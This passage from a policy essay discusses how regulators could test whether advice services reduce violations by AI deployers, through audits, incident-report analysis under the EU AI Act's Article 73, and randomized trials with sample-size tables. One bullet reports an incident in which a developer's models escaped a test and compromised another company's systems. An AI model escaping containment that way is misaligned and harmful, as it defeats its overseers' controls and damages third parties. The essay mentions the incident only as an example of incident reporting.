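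A deployer can follow every rule and still cause harm, so some audits should also measure errors. In a hospital, specialists could reread a random sample of scans and count the tumours that both the software and the radiologist missed. Advice to the hospital can change how radiologists use the software, though not the software itself. If one scan in 100 contains a tumour, 1,000 scans will contain only about ten, so researchers would have to pool results from many hospitals. For hiring software, they could send employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in a gap in work history.

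Complaints are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Applicants rarely complain about a program they don't know exists, so an adviser who persuades employers to disclose it may cause more complaints. A regulator can use complaints to find problems, but shouldn't judge its advice by them.

### Why incident reports mislead

Good advice can increase reports of serious incidents even as it makes the incidents less common. Suppose a group of deployers has 50 serious incidents a year and reports 20% of them, or 10. After receiving advice, the deployers have 40 incidents a year but recognise and report half of them, so reports double to 20.

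Part of the increase would come from staff who had learned what to look for. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents depends on people's willingness to report, the amount of AI in use, the harm per use, and what counts as one incident. They searched a public database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Some entries described one person, while others summarised a problem affecting thousands.

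A trial that relied on serious incidents would also have to be enormous. If 1% of deployers have one each year, detecting a fall to 0.8% would take about 35,000 deployers per group, even if every deployer offered the service used it and both groups reported every incident. The regulator would learn more if auditors searched a sample of deployers' logs for incidents and worked out what share the authorities had heard about. It could then tell whether a rise in reports came from more harm or better reporting.

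### Article 73 and the available data

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they happened. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has 15 days to report after it or the deployer learns of the incident, but only ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

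It is unclear how much of this applies yet. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, the duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products, including lifts and toys. But the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the definition of a high-risk system, along with deployers' duty to tell the provider about an incident. For now, a provider may therefore have to report incidents that deployers have no duty to tell it about. Most existing systems are also exempt, so there will probably be few reports before December 2027.

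The European Commission was due to publish guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It released a draft that September, and *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until 7 November. The Commission appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026.

Even when the duty applies fully, the reports will omit much of the harm that advice might prevent. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), providers would report incidents caused by foreseeable misuse, but not those caused by unexpected misuse or unexpected staff errors. Breaches of fundamental rights would count only if they were significant and on a large scale. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so a tumour missed by a hospital's software would not appear in these reports. Sidhu and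 colleagues note that the Act's definition also leaves out near misses.

Researchers may have trouble getting the reports too. National authorities must pass them to the Commission, but Mengesha and colleagues say that nobody has a duty to combine or publish them. Providers that the AI Office supervises report to that office instead, and it forwards the information to the country where the provider is based. If a Polish employer used hiring software from such a provider in Ireland, the details would go to the Irish authority.

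Other sources are no better for this purpose:

- *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has 105 entries on serious-incident reporting, of which 78 record that no rule exists.
- Public databases rely on news articles and lack activity logs and details of the system, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025).
- *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) found no sign of Article 73 reporting for 82.9% of the public incidents to which it applied the rule. But the study appeared in May 2026, before the duty took effect, so this isn't evidence that providers broke the law.
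- OpenAI told the AI Office about a July 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test and compromised part of another company's systems, as Bastians and Herbosch (2026) describe in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. That was a developer's own test, and it tells a regulator nothing about hospitals or employers.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests recording the circumstances in which a system was used, including whether anyone had audited it beforehand. To help test its advice, a regulator could also add a question to the reporting form about whether the deployer had used an advisory service.

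### The invitation trial

The regulator would first need a list of deployers, which New York City never had. It could send a random sample of firms a short questionnaire asking what software they use to make decisions about people. It should do this before randomly choosing which firms to offer help, because firms that have already received an offer may answer differently.

The regulator would then invite a random half of the deployers on the list to book a free consultation. The other half would get no invitation but could still use the service if they asked. A year later, auditors would visit a random sample from each half, including deployers that had ignored the invitation.

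The regulator can't force a firm to take advice and may not be allowed to refuse a firm that asks for it, so it randomises which deployers it invites to use the service. It then compares all invited deployers with all uninvited ones, whether or not they took advice, because comparing users with non-users would bring back the selection effect.

Suppose that 25% of invited deployers use the service, compared with 5% of the others, and that auditors find violations at 28.8% of invited deployers and 30% of the others. The estimated effect of the service is

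(28.8% − 30%) / (25% − 5%) = −1.2 / 20 = −0.06

or a fall of six percentage points. This describes the 20 deployers in every 100 that used the service because of the invitation. It doesn't describe the five that would have come anyway or the 75 that stayed away, who may need advice most.

The calculation assumes that the invitation has no effect except through the service. That is doubtful, because a letter from the EPA was enough to make some contractors apply for a certificate. If the letter alone reduced violations by 0.6 points across the invited group, the true effect of the service would be three points, but the formula would still give six. To avoid this, the regulator could send both groups the same letter about the rules but mention the consultation only in the invited group's copy.

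### How many audits the trial needs

For two groups of equal size, the approximate number of audits in each is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares in violation without and with advice. The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With p₁ at 30% and p₂ at 24%, n is about 860.

That assumes every invited deployer uses the service and no uninvited one does. If the invitation raises use by only 20 percentage points, the difference between the groups shrinks to a fifth, from six points to 1.2. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, the regulator needs about 25 times as many audits.

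| Increase in use caused by the invitation | Difference in violations | Audits per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 6 points | 860 |
| 60 points | 3.6 points | 2,400 |
| 40 points | 2.4 points | 5,400 |
| 20 points | 1.2 points | 21,500 |
| 1 point | 0.06 points | 8.6 million |

(Putting 30% and 28.8% directly into the formula gives about 22,600 instead of 21,500, because the shares in violation are slightly different.)

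If each audit took one day, 43,000 audits would occupy about 195 auditors for a year. No AI regulator is likely to pay for that. Improving how firms are invited would be much cheaper. OSHA's brochures raised requests by only about one percentage point, whereas in Ontario, where the associations contacted firms directly, 63% engaged. An adviser who telephones firms and offers an appointment might therefore make thousands of the audits unnecessary.

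### Designs for smaller populations

The cheapest option is to randomise the order of a waiting list. If 1,720 deployers ask for a consultation and the advisers can see only half of them this year, the regulator can draw lots to decide who goes first. It then audits everyone before the second half gets its consultations. Nearly all the firms in the first half will use the service, so 860 firms per group may be enough.

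This would also test advice among firms that had asked for it, which Ontario and Norway didn't do. The results would not apply to firms that never ask, and they would cover only the period before the second half of the firms gets advice. Firms on the list might also put off fixing a problem until the adviser arrives, which would make advice look more effective than it is.

A regulator that is opening offices around the country could launch the service in one region at a time, in random order. It would compare regions that have the service with regions still waiting, which accounts for national changes such as a new law. But deployers in the same region share trade associations and inspectors, so their results may be similar. If results within a region have a correlation of 0.02, 2,000 audits spread over ten regions give about as much precision as 400 independent ones. Comparing each region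 with its own earlier results would recover some of the lost precision.

A third option is to offer the service only to firms below a certain size and compare those just below the limit with those just above it, much as Li and Singleton did with OSHA's injury-rate cutoff. One possible limit is the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business, which requires fewer than 250 staff. The maximum fine for breaking Article 26 is now calculated the same way on both sides of that limit. The calculation changes at the upper limit for small mid-caps, so a comparison there would mix the effect of advice with the effect of a larger possible fine. With either limit, the result would apply only to firms near it, and the smallest firms may benefit more from advice than those with 240 staff.

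### Adding an inspection notice

To compare advice with deterrence, the regulator could divide deployers into four groups. It would invite firms in the first group to a consultation, send those in the second a notice that they might be inspected within the year, do both for the third, and do neither for the fourth. The notice would have to be true, so inspectors would need to visit some of the firms that received it.

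Testing the advice and the notice in one trial costs less than running two separate trials, because researchers can use the same audits to measure both effects. To measure the effect of advice, they compare the two groups that were offered it with the two that were not. With full take-up and effects of six points, about 430 deployers in each group would be enough for both comparisons.

Testing whether advice and enforcement strengthen each other takes far more audits. In the hypothetical industry at the beginning, their combined effect was three percentage points larger than the sum of their separate effects. Detecting that difference would take about 8,350 deployers in each of the four groups, even with full take-up. A regulator with a smaller budget could still learn whether advice, a notice or both reduced violations the most, if the differences were large.

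### Practical objections

Advisers can't visit every firm at once, and drawing lots is at least as fair as serving whoever hears about the service first. Some officials may still think it unfair to offer help to one firm and not another, but the regulator can invite the remaining firms when the trial ends.

The law may also require the regulator to help anyone who asks. Under Article 62 of the AI Act, member states could not refuse to answer half of deployers' questions to run a trial. An invitation trial avoids this problem because the service stays open to everyone. A waiting list suits extra help that the law doesn't require, such as a visit, as long as deployers facing an immediate danger don't have to wait.

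Researchers need to know which firms used the service and what auditors found at each firm. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus* (2026), a presentation to member states, says that the Act strongly protects the confidentiality of information obtained under it. A firm may still worry that an adviser's notes will reach an inspector. A statistics office could match the service's records to the auditors' by firm number and give the regulator only the totals. The regulator should also say in advance what auditors will do about violations. If they ignore a serious danger, someone may be hurt, but if they fine every mistake, firms may refuse to join the trial.

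Advice can also spread to the comparison group. If uninvited firms get a quarter of the benefit through competitors or trade associations, the difference between the groups shrinks by a quarter, and the trial needs almost 80% more audits to detect it. OSHA's inspections affected other sites owned by the same company, so the regulator should put all of a company's offices in the same group.

Software providers cause a bigger problem. Suppose 1,000 employers use the same hiring program, and an adviser helps one of the 500 invited employers spot a flaw. If the provider corrects it for every customer, all 1,000 employers improve and the trial shows no difference between the invited employers and the rest. The regulator could instead randomise by program, putting all of a program's customers in the same group. That would measure the benefit, but the trial would need enough programs for a fair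 comparison.
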